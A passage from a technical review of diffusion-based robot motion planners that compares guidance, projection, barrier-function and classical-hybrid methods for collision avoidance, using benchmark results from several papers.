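This peaks at |y| = λs², so the most likely path reaches the edge of the post only when λ is at least 10/s². That is 0.625 per centimetre for s = 4 cm and 2.5 per centimetre for s = 2 cm. λ must be larger when the examples agree more closely, so the same weight may not suit every part of a motion.

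Yang and colleagues also ran their own version of MPD, with a weight of 0.2, in cluttered tabletop scenes. It succeeded in 96 percent of runs among 25 small obstacles and in 59 percent after they added two large ones. In a scene of medium difficulty, it succeeded in 66 percent of runs with a complete view of the obstacles and in 36 percent with only a camera on the robot's wrist.

These failures have causes besides guidance, since no cost can account for an obstacle the camera has missed. The model had also trained on only 1,000 paths in an empty scene. The cost used the distance to a cloud of obstacle points, which is never negative. If those points lie only on the surface, the gradient pushes a hand that is already inside an obstacle further in.

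### Why no finite weight gives a guarantee

Increasing the guidance weight λ quickly reduces the share of samples that collide but never brings it to zero, even if the planner samples exactly from the guided distribution. For example, suppose 1 percent of the prior's trajectories are collision-free and have zero cost, while the other 99 percent collide and each have cost c. Then 40 percent of the guided samples collide when λc = 5, and about 0.4 percent collide when λc = 10.

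Slight collisions are the hardest to remove because their cost is so low. A weight that reduces the odds of a deep collision by a factor of 22,000 reduces the odds of a collision with a tenth of the cost by a factor of only 2.7. A safety margin helps by assigning a substantial cost to even light contact, but the factor exp(−λC) is still positive, so collisions are not ruled out. If the prior contains almost no collision-free trajectories for the scene, guidance has almost none to select.

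Raising the weight also makes the gradient steps longer. Suppose two obstacles are 2 cm apart and each step moves a colliding waypoint by 5 cm. A waypoint 1 cm inside the left obstacle lands 2 cm inside the right one, and the next step takes it back to where it started. Clipping the steps can prevent such jumps, but it also limits how far guidance can move a trajectory that needs a long detour.

*Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* reports that most final samples from one planner with a fixed soft penalty still violated the constraints. In a maze benchmark by Amiri and colleagues, however, every plan produced with guidance was valid, although only one rollout in ten succeeded. A planner can tell whether its trajectories satisfy the constraints only by checking them once they are finished, as MPD does.

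### Using several costs

When one collision cost has a misleading gradient, another may not. *EDMP* (Saha, Mandadi and colleagues, 2023) encloses every arm link and obstacle in a box and uses two types of collision cost. The first is the volume of overlap between a link's box and an obstacle's box. The second computes this overlap with a larger box that encloses the link's positions at two neighbouring waypoints, so it also responds to collisions between those waypoints.

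The costs also differ in their settings, which can change the direction of the push. Suppose a link's box overlaps a shelf board by 20 cm in width, 10 cm in depth and 2 cm in height, a volume of 400 cm³. Moving the link 1 cm vertically out of the board removes 200 cm³ of overlap, while moving it 1 cm back out of the shelf removes only 40 cm³. The gradient therefore mostly pushes the arm up or down, perhaps into the next compartment. If the program thickens the board until the vertical overlap is 12 cm, the same moves remove 200 and 240 cm³, so the strongest push is out of the shelf.

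EDMP uses 12 such costs. Each guides its own part of a batch, and at the end the planner keeps the trajectory with the smallest collision cost. On 100 scenes, the ensemble solved 89.3 percent of the problems, while the individual costs averaged 79.25 percent. That average includes the weaker costs, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble improves on the best one. EDMP also worked without retraining when the arm held an object, because the planner could treat the object as another link.

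*Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (May 2026) adds up the same 12 costs and uses the total to guide every candidate, so a collision that one cost misses can still affect the gradient through another. It also evaluates the costs on the clean estimate, whereas EDMP uses the noisy trajectory. The table compares the two methods on three sets of 1,800 arm problems from the MπNets collection. The sets differ in which of two classical planners could solve the problems.

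| Guidance | Only the global planner | Both planners | Only the hybrid planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMP, one cost per candidate | 75.9% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| Summed costs, noisy trajectory | 89.4% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Summed costs, clean estimate | 94.2% | 96.9% | 96.7% |

Using the clean estimate improved the success rate by about 5 points on every set. The larger gap between EDMP and the new method has several possible causes, since they also differ in training and in when guidance starts.

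### Choosing when to start

Early guidance has more steps in which to change the route, but it has to work with a trajectory that is still mostly noise. The May 2026 method chooses the starting step separately for each problem. It computes the total cost Jₖ of the clean estimate for each of its 500 candidates, then converts the costs into weights and measures how even they are:

wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/0.1)

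U = 1 / Σₖ wₖ²

U is 500 if all the candidates have the same cost and close to 1 if one has a far lower cost than the rest. The planner smooths U over the denoising steps and turns guidance on when U levels off, which is meant to detect its peak. At that point, the noise should be low enough to judge the costs, but the candidates should not yet have settled into particular local minima.

This rule succeeded on 96.88 percent of the problems that both classical planners could solve. Guiding through all 256 denoising steps succeeded on 96.22 percent, and guiding only through the last 32 succeeded on 90.88 percent. Starting early clearly helped, but the adaptive rule's advantage over starting immediately is about 12 problems in 1,800, which could be chance.

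Other planners deliberately apply guidance only late in denoising. *G2DP* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, applies gradients only in the final stages because the early steps settle the overall shape of the trajectory, and a gradient there can disrupt the intended manoeuvre. *SearchDiffusion* (2026), a planner for robots that look for objects, guides only the last five steps and works on clean controls. Late guidance makes sense when the prior already produces a good route that needs small corrections, but an arm whose usual route is blocked may need a different one.

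Yang and colleagues instead apply guidance repeatedly while the robot moves. The robot executes the first two of 32 waypoints, then the planner adds a little noise to the rest and denoises them again using guidance and the latest camera data. Each round starts from a plan that already partly avoids the obstacles, so the effects of weak guidance can add up.

With only the wrist camera, this raised success from 36 to 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for replanning from pure noise each time. When a real arm had to pick up a roll of tape among clutter, the method succeeded in four of five trials and MPD succeeded in none. The cost function accounts only for the robot's hand, so the elbow can still hit something.

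### Adding learned potentials

Luo and colleagues replace the hand-written collision cost with a learned one. Their network assigns each trajectory an energy E, which depends on the obstacles and is low for trajectories that resemble solved examples. The gradient of the energy serves as the noise estimate. For a scene with more obstacles than the training scenes had, the planner divides them into groups, which may overlap, and adds the energies:

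E(x) = E(x; obstacles 1 to 4) + E(x; obstacles 3 to 6)

Probability is proportional to exp(−E), so adding energies multiplies probabilities. Suppose one distribution is uniform over all trajectories that avoid the first group of obstacles, and another is uniform over all those that avoid the second group. Their product is uniform over the trajectories that avoid both groups, which is what the planner needs. Example trajectories are rarely spread so evenly, and Luo and colleagues describe the sum as an approximation when the distributions are not uniform.

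Adding the energies at a noisy step introduces another error, because it doesn't give the same distribution as adding noise to the product of the clean distributions. For example, the product of two identical Gaussians of variance 1 has variance 1/2, and adding noise of variance 1 makes it 3/2. If the noise is added first, each Gaussian has variance 2 and their product has variance 1.

The method still worked well. Luo and colleagues trained a model on mazes with six obstacles and tested it with 12, drawing 20 candidates per problem. It solved 97 percent of the problems when they added energies and 64 percent when they gave the network all 12 obstacles at once. In a test with two arms working side by side and nine obstacles, up from five in training, the success rates were 87.8 and 58.1 percent. A model trained on mazes with up to 12 obstacles solved 98.2 percent, so adding energies mainly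 saves training data, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of energies.

A learned energy can reflect how whole trajectories get around an obstacle, which may be why it avoids some of the places where a planner following a signed-distance gradient gets stuck. Luo and colleagues' planner solved every problem in the mazes with concave obstacles. They also argue that it is probabilistically complete because the model gives every trajectory a positive probability density, but this means that colliding trajectories always have some probability too.

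Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition*, apply the idea to vehicles, with a separate term for each obstacle condition:

ε̂′ = ε̂(no obstacles) + Σⱼ νⱼ · ( ε̂(obstacle j) − ε̂(no obstacles) )

With one obstacle and ν = 1 + w, this is the classifier-free guidance that CAMPD uses. Mao and colleagues warn that adding ordinary noise estimates can produce a field that circulates, so following it doesn't steadily lower any energy. They avoid this by computing each estimate as the gradient of an energy.

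A filter rejects candidate trajectories from the combined model that collide or turn too sharply, and if several batches fail, the vehicle stops. In simulation, planning took 0.21 seconds on average and failed 0.57 percent of the time.

### Noise that flows around obstacles

All these methods correct a model whose noising process ignores obstacles. Ordinary noise spreads an example straight through walls, so the reverse process can pass through them too. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Heat-inspired Diffusion with Insulators for Collision Free Motion Planning*, replace it with a process modelled on heat:

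∂u/∂t = ∇ · (K(x)∇u)

Here u is the amount of heat at each point and K is the conductivity, which is zero inside obstacles. Heat starts at the goal and spreads through the free space, flowing around the obstacles. Chang and colleagues use a modified version of this equation that is faster to compute.

For each noise level, a network learns from a top-down image of the map the direction in which the logarithm of the heat rises fastest. A point robot starts somewhere on the map and follows this direction, with small random steps added. Its successive positions during denoising form the path, whereas MPD denoises a whole trajectory at once. If walls enclose a goal, its heat can't escape, so the robot isn't drawn toward it.

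Chang and colleagues ran 100 samples on each of 100 maps for each type of problem. With a single goal, 98.5 percent of the samples reached it, compared with 34.2 percent for ordinary diffusion. With two goals, one of them walled off, all the samples reached the open goal, compared with 30.2 percent for ordinary diffusion. Adding RRT*, a classical planner, to ordinary diffusion raised its two-goal success rate to only 50.3 percent because the model kept selecting the unreachable goal.

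The test held a sample in place when it ran into an obstacle. The sample could then move on and still count as a success, so these figures don't show how often samples hit obstacles. The heat calculation is also hard to extend to robot arms. It uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the same resolution in a seven-joint arm's configuration space would need about 4.4 trillion cells.

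## Enforcing obstacle constraints during denoising

Guidance makes collisions less likely, but no finite guidance weight rules them out. Other planners treat obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint, which every trajectory they return must satisfy. The finished trajectory x₀ must belong to a feasible set S, usually the set of all trajectories whose waypoints all have nonnegative clearance.

A trajectory in S can still be unsafe because it is unlike anything in the training data or because the robot cannot follow it. Suppose a planner has learned to cross a maze from examples, and someone then adds an obstacle to one corridor. If the constraint covers only the new obstacle, a path through a maze wall can satisfy it. The planner avoids walls only because no example crosses one, so a correction that moves the path far from the learned distribution can avoid the obstacle but send the robot into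 a wall. A correction that shifts one waypoint 20 cm sideways without moving its neighbours can also require more acceleration than the robot can produce.

### Projecting after every step

Projection replaces a trajectory x by the nearest feasible one:

P(x) = the y in S that minimizes ‖y − x‖²

For a joint limit, projection clips the angle to the allowed range. If a waypoint lies 4 cm from the centre of a round post of radius 10 cm, projection moves it 6 cm straight out to the surface. When the constraints also cover speeds or the segments between waypoints, the waypoints can't be projected separately, and a numerical solver has to find the projected trajectory y.

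The simplest design generates a trajectory in the ordinary way and projects it once at the end. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, project throughout. Their sampler runs several iterations at each noise level, each of which does the following:

1. It moves the trajectory a short way along the score, toward higher log-density.
2. It adds a little fresh noise.
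3. It projects the result onto S.

As a formula, with step size γ and Gaussian noise z, each iteration is

x ← P( x + γ · ∇ log p(x) + √(2γ) · z )

Without the noise, this would be projected gradient ascent, a standard way to maximize a function under constraints. Here the function is the log-density, so each iteration makes the trajectory more typical of the examples and then restores feasibility.

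Each iteration starts from a feasible trajectory, so the update can move it outside the feasible set S by at most the length of the update. The updates get smaller toward the end of denoising, and so do the corrections. A trajectory projected only at the end may need a very large correction. Christopher and colleagues also prove that projecting a trajectory before an update doesn't increase its expected distance from S after the update, and usually reduces it.

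The proof assumes that S is convex, which means that the average of any two feasible trajectories is feasible. Joint limits and speed limits have this property, but obstacle avoidance doesn't, because the average of a path that passes to the left of a post and one that passes to the right can go through the post.

Projected diffusion nevertheless worked on two flat maps with obstacles added at test time. A single sample was feasible in every run on both maps, compared with 77.1 percent of runs on one map and 53.3 percent on the other for MPD. Path lengths were similar. Passing MPD's samples to an optimizer didn't change either percentage. A single projection at the end didn't help either, although it used the same solver as projected diffusion. This is probably because a finished path through an obstacle is a bad starting point for a solver, whereas during denoising the network can reshape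 the whole path after each small correction.

Projection adds computing time because the solver has to run at every iteration. Christopher and colleagues suggest starting each solve from the previous solution, or projecting only in later steps. They also acknowledge that projecting noisy samples pulls them away from the distribution the model learned.

### Barrier conditions

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, bring a waypoint out of an obstacle gradually. They treat denoising as a motion, in which each waypoint travels from its old position to its new one with some velocity u. They then limit this velocity with a barrier function b, which is nonnegative where the waypoint is safe. For a round post of radius r centred at c, one choice is

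b(x) = ‖x − c‖²/r² − 1

which is −1 at the centre and 0 at the surface. The velocity has to satisfy

∇b(x) · u + k · b(x) ≥ 0

for some positive constant k. (Xiao and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of b in place of k · b.) A waypoint outside the post may approach it, but more and more slowly as it gets close. A waypoint inside has to move outward, faster the deeper it is.

At each denoising step, SafeDiffuser computes the velocity that the diffusion model would give each waypoint. It then finds the closest velocity that satisfies the obstacle-avoidance condition. Finding this velocity is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which solvers handle efficiently.

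The constant k determines how strict the method is. If each step has length Δ, the condition requires, to a first approximation, that

b(new position) ≥ (1 − kΔ) · b(old position)

With kΔ = 0.1, a violation shrinks by at least a tenth per step, while kΔ = 1 requires it to disappear in one step, which makes the method almost the same as projecting at every step.

The condition also prevents a waypoint that is already outside an obstacle from ever passing through it. Waypoints start at random positions, so some start on the wrong side. When the model pulls such a waypoint toward the rest of the path, it can get stuck against the obstacle's surface. Every waypoint may then be safe while the segment between two of them crosses the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, and they offer two alternatives to the basic "robust" version:

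- **The relaxed version** allows violations at a price early on and gradually removes this allowance. It then runs extra denoising steps, 50 in the maze tests, with the full constraint in force.
- **The time-varying version** requires b ≥ γ instead of b ≥ 0. The threshold γ starts at or below each waypoint's initial value of b and rises to zero by the end, so waypoints can pass through obstacles while the path is still taking shape.

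In a maze with two added obstacles, plain Diffuser scored −0.98 and −0.89 on a scale like that of b, so its paths went deep into both. SafeDiffuser's reported violations were below one millionth. Its average task score was between 0.76 and 0.81, compared with 1.02 for Diffuser, and each denoising step took about 0.11 seconds instead of 0.007. On a robot arm with joint-angle limits, enforcing the limits raised the task reward from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because it also prevented collisions.

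### What "probability 1" covers

Xiao and colleagues say a denoising process has finite-time diffusion invariance if, from some step onward, every waypoint is safe. Their main theorem is that the robust version has this property "with almost probability 1" if the barrier condition holds at every waypoint and every step.

For a waypoint that starts outside the obstacles, the proof needs no probability. The condition doesn't let b decrease once it reaches zero, so the waypoint can't enter. For a waypoint that starts inside, the violation shrinks exponentially, which brings it ever closer to the surface without reaching it. The proof relies on noise for the rest. If the noise in each step has a probability p of carrying the waypoint across, then the chance that this happens within j steps is

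1 − (1 − p)^j

which approaches 1 as j grows.

A real planner has a limited number of denoising steps, and the noise fades toward the end. If a waypoint inside an obstacle has a 10 percent chance of getting out at each step (p = 0.1), it has a 99.5 percent chance of getting out within 50 steps. If 100 waypoints start inside obstacles and get out independently, the chance that all of them get out is only about 60 percent.

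The waypoints that remain inside an obstacle are barely inside it. With kΔ = 0.1, a waypoint that starts near the centre of a post with a 10 cm radius is at most about a quarter of a millimetre inside after 50 steps, so a small safety margin would fix the problem in practice. The theorem for the time-varying version is not probabilistic, because every waypoint starts on the permitted side of the moving threshold.

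The probability in the theorem is only over the random numbers that the sampler draws. It doesn't account for errors in the map or for whether the robot can follow the plan. The theorem also covers only the waypoints, and Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between them to a lower-level controller.

### Correcting only the clean estimate

DiRecT, which Giaretta and colleagues published in June 2026, imposes the constraint only on the finished trajectory. It adapts an approach that Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, developed for flow matching. In its ideal form, the method adds a push u to the denoising process and looks for the push with the lowest total effort,

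½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt

averaged over the noise, that makes the finished trajectory feasible. The average effort equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the pushed process and the original one. The push with the lowest effort therefore keeps the sampler as close as possible to the learned model.

Finding that push would mean optimizing through many evaluations of the neural network for every possible course of the noise, which takes far too much computation. DiRecT approximates it one step at a time:

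1. It takes an ordinary denoising step, which gives a noisy trajectory x.
2. It computes the clean estimate x̂₀ from x.
3. It finds a feasible trajectory y that is close to x̂₀ and, if the user wishes, has a low cost, such as a short length.
4. It adds √ᾱ · (y − x̂₀) to x and continues denoising from there.

At the last step, it returns y itself. Without a cost, y is simply the projection of the clean estimate.

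The factor √ᾱ comes from the noising formula, in which a noisy trajectory is √ᾱ times a clean one plus noise. Step 4 replaces the clean part and keeps the noise. If ᾱ = 0.25 and the solver moves a waypoint of the clean estimate by 10 cm, the noisy waypoint moves by 5 cm. The network may not preserve the correction, so its next clean estimate can collide again and need another one.

### The case against projecting noisy trajectories

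Giaretta and colleagues argue that earlier methods impose the constraint in the wrong place. Their argument has four parts:

1. The robot executes only the finished trajectory, so the constraint applies only to that trajectory.
2. Noisy versions of good trajectories often violate the constraint.
3. Forcing a noisy trajectory to satisfy it therefore gives the network inputs unlike those it saw in training, which makes its predictions worse.
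4. The remaining denoising steps don't fully repair the damage.

The earlier example of a post of radius 0.3 and a path that passes 0.5 from its centre illustrates the claim about noisy versions. At ᾱ = 0.5, the noisy offset of a waypoint beside the post is 0.35 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the waypoint falls inside the post 29 percent of the time. With 20 such waypoints, only about one noisy version in 1,000 avoids the post, although the path itself is safe. The noising formula also shrinks the path toward zero, so a constraint at the post's true position would be in the wrong place.

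Giaretta and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of whether projecting noisy trajectories harms the final result. They compared DiRecT with projected coupled diffusion (PCD), which projects the noisy trajectories, on a task in which two robots each push a T-shaped block under a speed limit, with a cost that encourages them to take different paths. Both methods used the same projection routine once per denoising step. With one choice of cost, DiRecT had a task score of 0.924 and PCD 0.890, while the model without constraints scored 0.928. This supports the argument against projecting noisy trajectories, but the difference is small.

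The best argument for projecting early is that the overall route forms early. By the end, a path may be so deep in an obstacle that no solver can repair it, as Christopher and colleagues found when they used a single final projection. Their result favours making corrections during denoising, as DiRecT also does, but it doesn't show that the noisy trajectory is the right thing to correct.

Correcting the clean estimate also has a weakness at high noise levels. The estimate is blurred and may run through the middle of an obstacle, where the nearest way out is a poor guide to which side is better. In the maze and arm tests, Giaretta and colleagues applied both DiRecT and projected diffusion only in the second half of denoising, when ᾱ is above about 0.5, so the tests don't show how either method would perform at the highest noise levels, where the argument against projecting noisy trajectories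 should be strongest.

### Tests in a maze and on an arm

In the maze tests, a small ball has to reach a fixed target while avoiding obstacles that were not in the training data. The "narrow" version leaves less room than the "broad" one. Giaretta and colleagues ran 100 trials per method. In each trial, they sampled one plan of 384 waypoints, and a simple controller then drove the ball along it.

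| Method | Broad: safe plans | Broad: safe rollouts | Broad: planning time | Narrow: safe plans | Narrow: safe rollouts | Narrow: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 0% | 0.3 s | 0% | 0% | 0.3 s |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 3.6 s | 0% | 0% | 3.6 s |
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 22% | 46 s | 42% | 78% | 113 s |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 100% | 4% | 149 s | 0% | 0% | 510 s |
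| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100% | 52% | 487 s | 76% | 37% | 1,424 s |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 100% | 4% | 129 s | 0% | 0% | 385 s |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 18 s | 100% | 94% | 98 s |

In the broad maze, projected diffusion and all three versions of SafeDiffuser satisfied the obstacle constraint in every plan, but most of their rollouts failed. According to Giaretta and colleagues, these methods met the constraint by moving plans far from the learned distribution, and the resulting plans often went through the maze's own walls. The ball can't follow a plan through a wall, so it leaves the planned path and may hit an added obstacle. DiRecT's plans stayed closer to the training examples, and nearly all its rollouts were safe.

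Safe rollouts can still score poorly on the task. In the narrow maze, projected diffusion had more safe rollouts than safe plans, but its average task score was 0.16, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT. Many of its rollouts were probably safe because the ball made little progress.

The arm task uses much shorter plans. The planner generates 16 steps, and the robot executes four before replanning. The arm's hand has to reach a line on the far side of six pillars. At test time, Giaretta and colleagues enlarged one pillar and restricted sideways movement. DiRecT was safe in all 100 trials, guidance in 88, projected diffusion in 77, robust SafeDiffuser in 37 and Diffuser in six. Guidance was therefore safe more often than projected diffusion and robust SafeDiffuser, which impose hard constraints, but it took 6.6 seconds to sample, compared with 1.4 for projected diffusion and 0.7 for DiRecT.

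Part of DiRecT's lead may be due to the changes Giaretta and colleagues had to make to the competing methods. They required plans to obey a linear model of the robot's dynamics, fitted to the training data, and the competing methods weren't designed for this requirement. They also ran every method with the DDPM sampler, although Christopher and colleagues designed projected diffusion for a different one. Li and colleagues point out in the HardFlow paper that the interpretation of projected diffusion as gradient ascent doesn't generally hold for other samplers. The results are strong evidence that DiRecT works well on these tasks, but they are a less reliable guide to how well the other methods could do.

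### When the solver fails

Giaretta and colleagues prove that DiRecT's output satisfies the constraint if its last optimization returns a feasible trajectory. The proof takes one line because the output is the trajectory which that optimization returns. Li and colleagues state a similar result for HardFlow, assuming only that a feasible trajectory exists.

With obstacles, the problem is nonconvex, and a practical solver can fail to find a feasible trajectory even when one exists. Like CHOMP, it can get stuck in a local minimum, or it can run out of time. In the narrow maze, the general-purpose solver IPOPT sometimes failed to find a feasible solution within its limit of 200 iterations, which is why only 42 percent of projected diffusion's plans were safe there. DiRecT used the same solver, and all 100 of its plans were safe, probably because its clean estimates gave the solver better starting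 points.

Convex constraints don't have this problem. In the block-pushing task, where the only hard constraint was a speed limit, every trajectory from both PCD and DiRecT stayed within the limit, compared with 65 percent of those from the unconstrained model.

DiRecT's guarantee also doesn't depend on the diffusion model. It would hold for a planner that generated random noise and projected it once, as long as the projection succeeded. The choice between methods therefore depends on how often each method's solver succeeds and how good the resulting trajectories are. A planner still needs to check the final trajectory and reject it if the solver has failed, as in best-of-N sampling.

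### Robot teams

The optimization problem is much harder to solve for a team of robots. A team of twenty has 190 pairs, so with 64 waypoints per robot, the distances between robots alone add 12,160 nonconvex constraints.

PCD projects only onto the speed limits and uses guidance to keep the robots apart. Giaretta and colleagues instead impose speed limits, obstacle avoidance and separation together, with a solver written for GPUs. The solver replaces each collision condition with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. To keep these problems solvable, it allows trajectories to violate the collision conditions but penalizes the violations more heavily with each iteration. It stops after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not the trajectories are feasible.

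The table shows the valid fraction on the Highways map, where robots circulate around a central block. PCD-SHD is the version of PCD that did better in these tests. Giaretta and colleagues also tried projecting Diffuser's finished samples once with their own solver.

| Robots | Speed limit | PCD-SHD | One final projection | DiRecT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | 78.1% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| 12 | Low | 11.9% | 7.5% | 99.7% |
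| 20 | Low | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| 20 | Medium | 1.0% | 49.9% | 100.0% |
| 12 | High | 30.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Under a low speed limit, correcting the trajectories throughout the second half of denoising greatly improved the results. Under a high speed limit, a single projection at the end was almost as good for 12 robots, since faster robots have more ways to get out of each other's path. The single projection was also much faster, taking about 10 seconds for a batch of 128 candidates with 20 robots, compared with 127 seconds for DiRecT.

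Even DiRecT returned many invalid trajectories in the hardest settings. On the Conveyor map, which has two narrow corridors, 72.4 percent of its trajectories were valid with 20 robots and a low speed limit. It found at least one collision-free candidate for each of the 100 sets of starting positions, so most of the failures probably came from the solver rather than from impossible problems.

Liang, Koenig and Fioretto (2026), in *Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, avoid most of the large nonconvex projections by dividing the problem into smaller ones:

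1. They split the free space into convex regions that don't overlap.
2. A planner that moves the robots on a grid decides when each robot enters and leaves each region.
3. A diffusion model generates the motion within each region. After each denoising step, the program projects the trajectories back into the region.
4. If the result contains collisions, a second round of denoising with stricter projections repairs it.

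Projecting onto a convex region is fast and reliable. If two consecutive waypoints are projected onto the same convex region, the straight segment between them also stays inside it. Liang and colleagues report that the method scales to 100 robots.

Robots can still hit one another. Guidance keeps robots in the same region apart, and the repair step handles any remaining collisions. Liang and colleagues treat different regions as independent, but robots near a shared border can still collide. For example, two robots of radius 5 cm overlap if they are directly across the border from each other and each centre is 3 cm from it. The final check therefore has to compare robots in different regions as well.

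*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, May 2026) extends SafeDiffuser to teams of robots. It uses one barrier function for each robot-obstacle pair and one for each pair of robots. In the centralized version, a single quadratic program covers the whole team. In the decentralized version, each robot solves its own, using predictions of where its neighbours will be. The robots in each pair share responsibility for staying apart and keep an extra margin proportional to the possible prediction error.

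The accompanying theorem guarantees safety "with probability 1", but it assumes that every quadratic program has a solution. Ravish and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail in dense crowds. By default, the method imposes the conditions only on the first waypoint of each plan. The later waypoints are safe only if the denoiser's smoothing extends the margin to them, or if the planner imposes the conditions on all waypoints for some of the steps. During execution, a safety filter applies the same conditions to each move.

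In a simulated maze of 36 rooms with eight robots, the centralized version reduced the average number of violations per run from 87 to 40, and the decentralized version reduced it from 89 to 71. Each average covers three runs of 700 time steps. All the robots reached their goals.

Many of these violations may have been close passes rather than collisions, because the count includes robots that come within 0.09 of a wall. But the planner was supposed to keep them at least 0.11 away, so even a close pass means the constraint failed. The count covers only walls and the outer boundary, so it leaves out collisions between robots.

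## Combining diffusion with classical planners, or doing without it

Best-of-N sampling, guidance and projection can all fail on a problem that has a solution. A planner is sound if every path it returns is collision-free, and complete if it finds a path whenever one exists. RRT is only probabilistically complete, so it can never determine that no path exists. Several groups have put a diffusion model inside a classical planner to combine the model's speed with the planner's guarantees. Others keep the denoising procedure but drop the learned model. For many problems, a fast classical planner may be enough without denoising or a learned model.

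### What a collision check can't provide

An exact collision check makes any sampler sound, but it can't make the sampler complete. If a new shelf leaves only a route over the top, and the model generates only routes around the sides, the planner rejects every candidate, however long it runs.

Probabilistic completeness returns if, on every solvable problem, each new candidate has at least some fixed chance p > 0 of being valid, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance of N failures in a row is then at most (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero. Two conditions together ensure this:

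- **Full support.** The sampler gives every region of trajectory space, however small, a positive probability.
- **A solution with room around it.** Some valid trajectory stays valid when it changes slightly, and the planner's format can express it. A curve with 22 control points can't follow a maze with 50 turns, so p is zero there however random the sampler is.

Luo and colleagues' completeness argument, that their model gives every trajectory a positive density, supplies only the first condition.

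Full support is easy to obtain by adding a little Gaussian noise to every finished sample, but it guarantees little in practice. If each candidate has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being valid, a planner that generates 100 trajectories in 0.07 seconds, as CAMPD does, needs 22 years on average to find a valid one. A more practical approach is to call a probabilistically complete planner such as RRT-Connect after a set number of failures. The combination is then also probabilistically complete, regardless of what the network generates.

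### Diffusion as a starting guess

A diffusion model can supply the varied starting trajectories, or seeds, that an optimizer needs. The seeds don't have to be collision-free, because the optimizer repairs them and a final check determines whether the robot may use the result.

*DiffusionSeeder* (Huang, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2024) builds such a planner around cuRobo, an optimizer that runs on a GPU. On its own, cuRobo optimizes many trajectories in parallel, using straight lines in configuration space as seeds. If they all fail, it calls a graph-based planner for new seeds, which can bring planning time up to half a second. DiffusionSeeder replaces both sources of seeds with a network that takes a depth image, the camera's pose, the arm's joint angles and the target pose of the hand. The network generates 12 trajectories of 32 waypoints in five denoising steps, which take about 6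 milliseconds in total, and cuRobo then optimizes them.

The training data came from cuRobo, which solved 15 million problems in 3 million simulated scenes. Huang and colleagues gave five times the normal weight to examples that had needed the graph-based planner, because a straight line is already a good enough seed for the other examples.

They tested the planner on 1,791 arm problems in new scenes of the same types as the training scenes. The planner received a single depth image of each scene, but they checked for collisions against the complete scene. It solved 85.1 percent of the problems in 15 milliseconds with 25 optimizer iterations, and 86.2 percent in 45 milliseconds with 475 iterations. The difference is about 20 problems and could be chance, since the scores for intermediate settings went up and down. These times exclude the 30 milliseconds needed to turn the depth image into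 a distance map.

| Test | DiffusionSeeder | cuRobo alone |
|---|---|---|
| One depth image | 85.8% in 17 ms | 77.9% in 207 ms |
| Complete map for the optimizer | 97.0% in 16 ms | 99.8% in 68 ms |
| Narrow passages unlike the training scenes, one depth image | 52.4% | 52.4% |

With a complete map, the learned seeds made planning faster but slightly less likely to succeed, although the network still received only the depth image. In the unfamiliar narrow passages, they did not improve the success rate. Their clearest benefit was in the slowest cases. At the 98th percentile of planning time, DiffusionSeeder was 22 times faster than cuRobo with a complete map and 36 times faster with a depth image, because it never waits for the graph-based planner.

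Variety among the seeds matters a great deal. With 200 optimizer iterations, a single seed solved 42.8 percent of the problems and 12 seeds solved 85.1 percent, while 32 seeds did no better than 12. The optimizer matters just as much. Only about 38 percent of the network's raw trajectories were collision-free, and the network alone solved 31.5 percent of the problems even with 1,024 samples for each. The 31.5 percent figure understates what sampling could do, because Huang and colleagues picked the sample whose hand ended closest to the target before checking it for collisions. A larger batch therefore made the hand position more accurate without making the path safer.

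### How bad a seed can be

A seed that grazes an obstacle is much easier to repair than one that passes through the middle of it, as the results in *PRESTO* (Seo, Cho and colleagues, 2024) illustrate. The planner represents a new scene by checking which of a fixed set of arm positions, taken from earlier plans, would collide in it. The set includes only positions that collide in some training scenes and not in others, since a position that never collides gives no information about the scene. A diffusion model takes the list of collision results as input, and an optimizer then refines the model's samples.

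The hardest test scenes were shelves with three or four objects in each compartment. Before optimization, the model, which took a list of arm positions as input, succeeded on 51.1 percent of the 180 problems, and a version that took a point cloud instead succeeded on 47.2 percent. The average worst penetration into an obstacle was 3.7 cm with the list of arm positions and 12.3 cm with the point cloud. Seo and colleagues found that the shallower collisions let the optimizer converge faster.

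With one second per problem, PRESTO solved 90.6 percent of these problems. The same optimizer without learned seeds was 37.3 percentage points behind. A two-tree version of RRT solved 46.7 percent in one second and needed 2.3 seconds to reach 90 percent. RRT ran on a CPU and PRESTO on a GPU, so the difference partly reflects the hardware. PRESTO as described can also return a trajectory that collides, because it picks the one with the fewest colliding waypoints, so it needs a final check that can reject the result.

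Guidance helps less when an optimizer runs afterward. In PRESTO's hardest scenes, guidance raised success before optimization from 51.1 to 92.8 percent. But computing the gradients took an average of 0.38 seconds in somewhat easier scenes, and the optimizer could have used that time. In DiffusionSeeder, guidance raised the final success rate by only half a percentage point.

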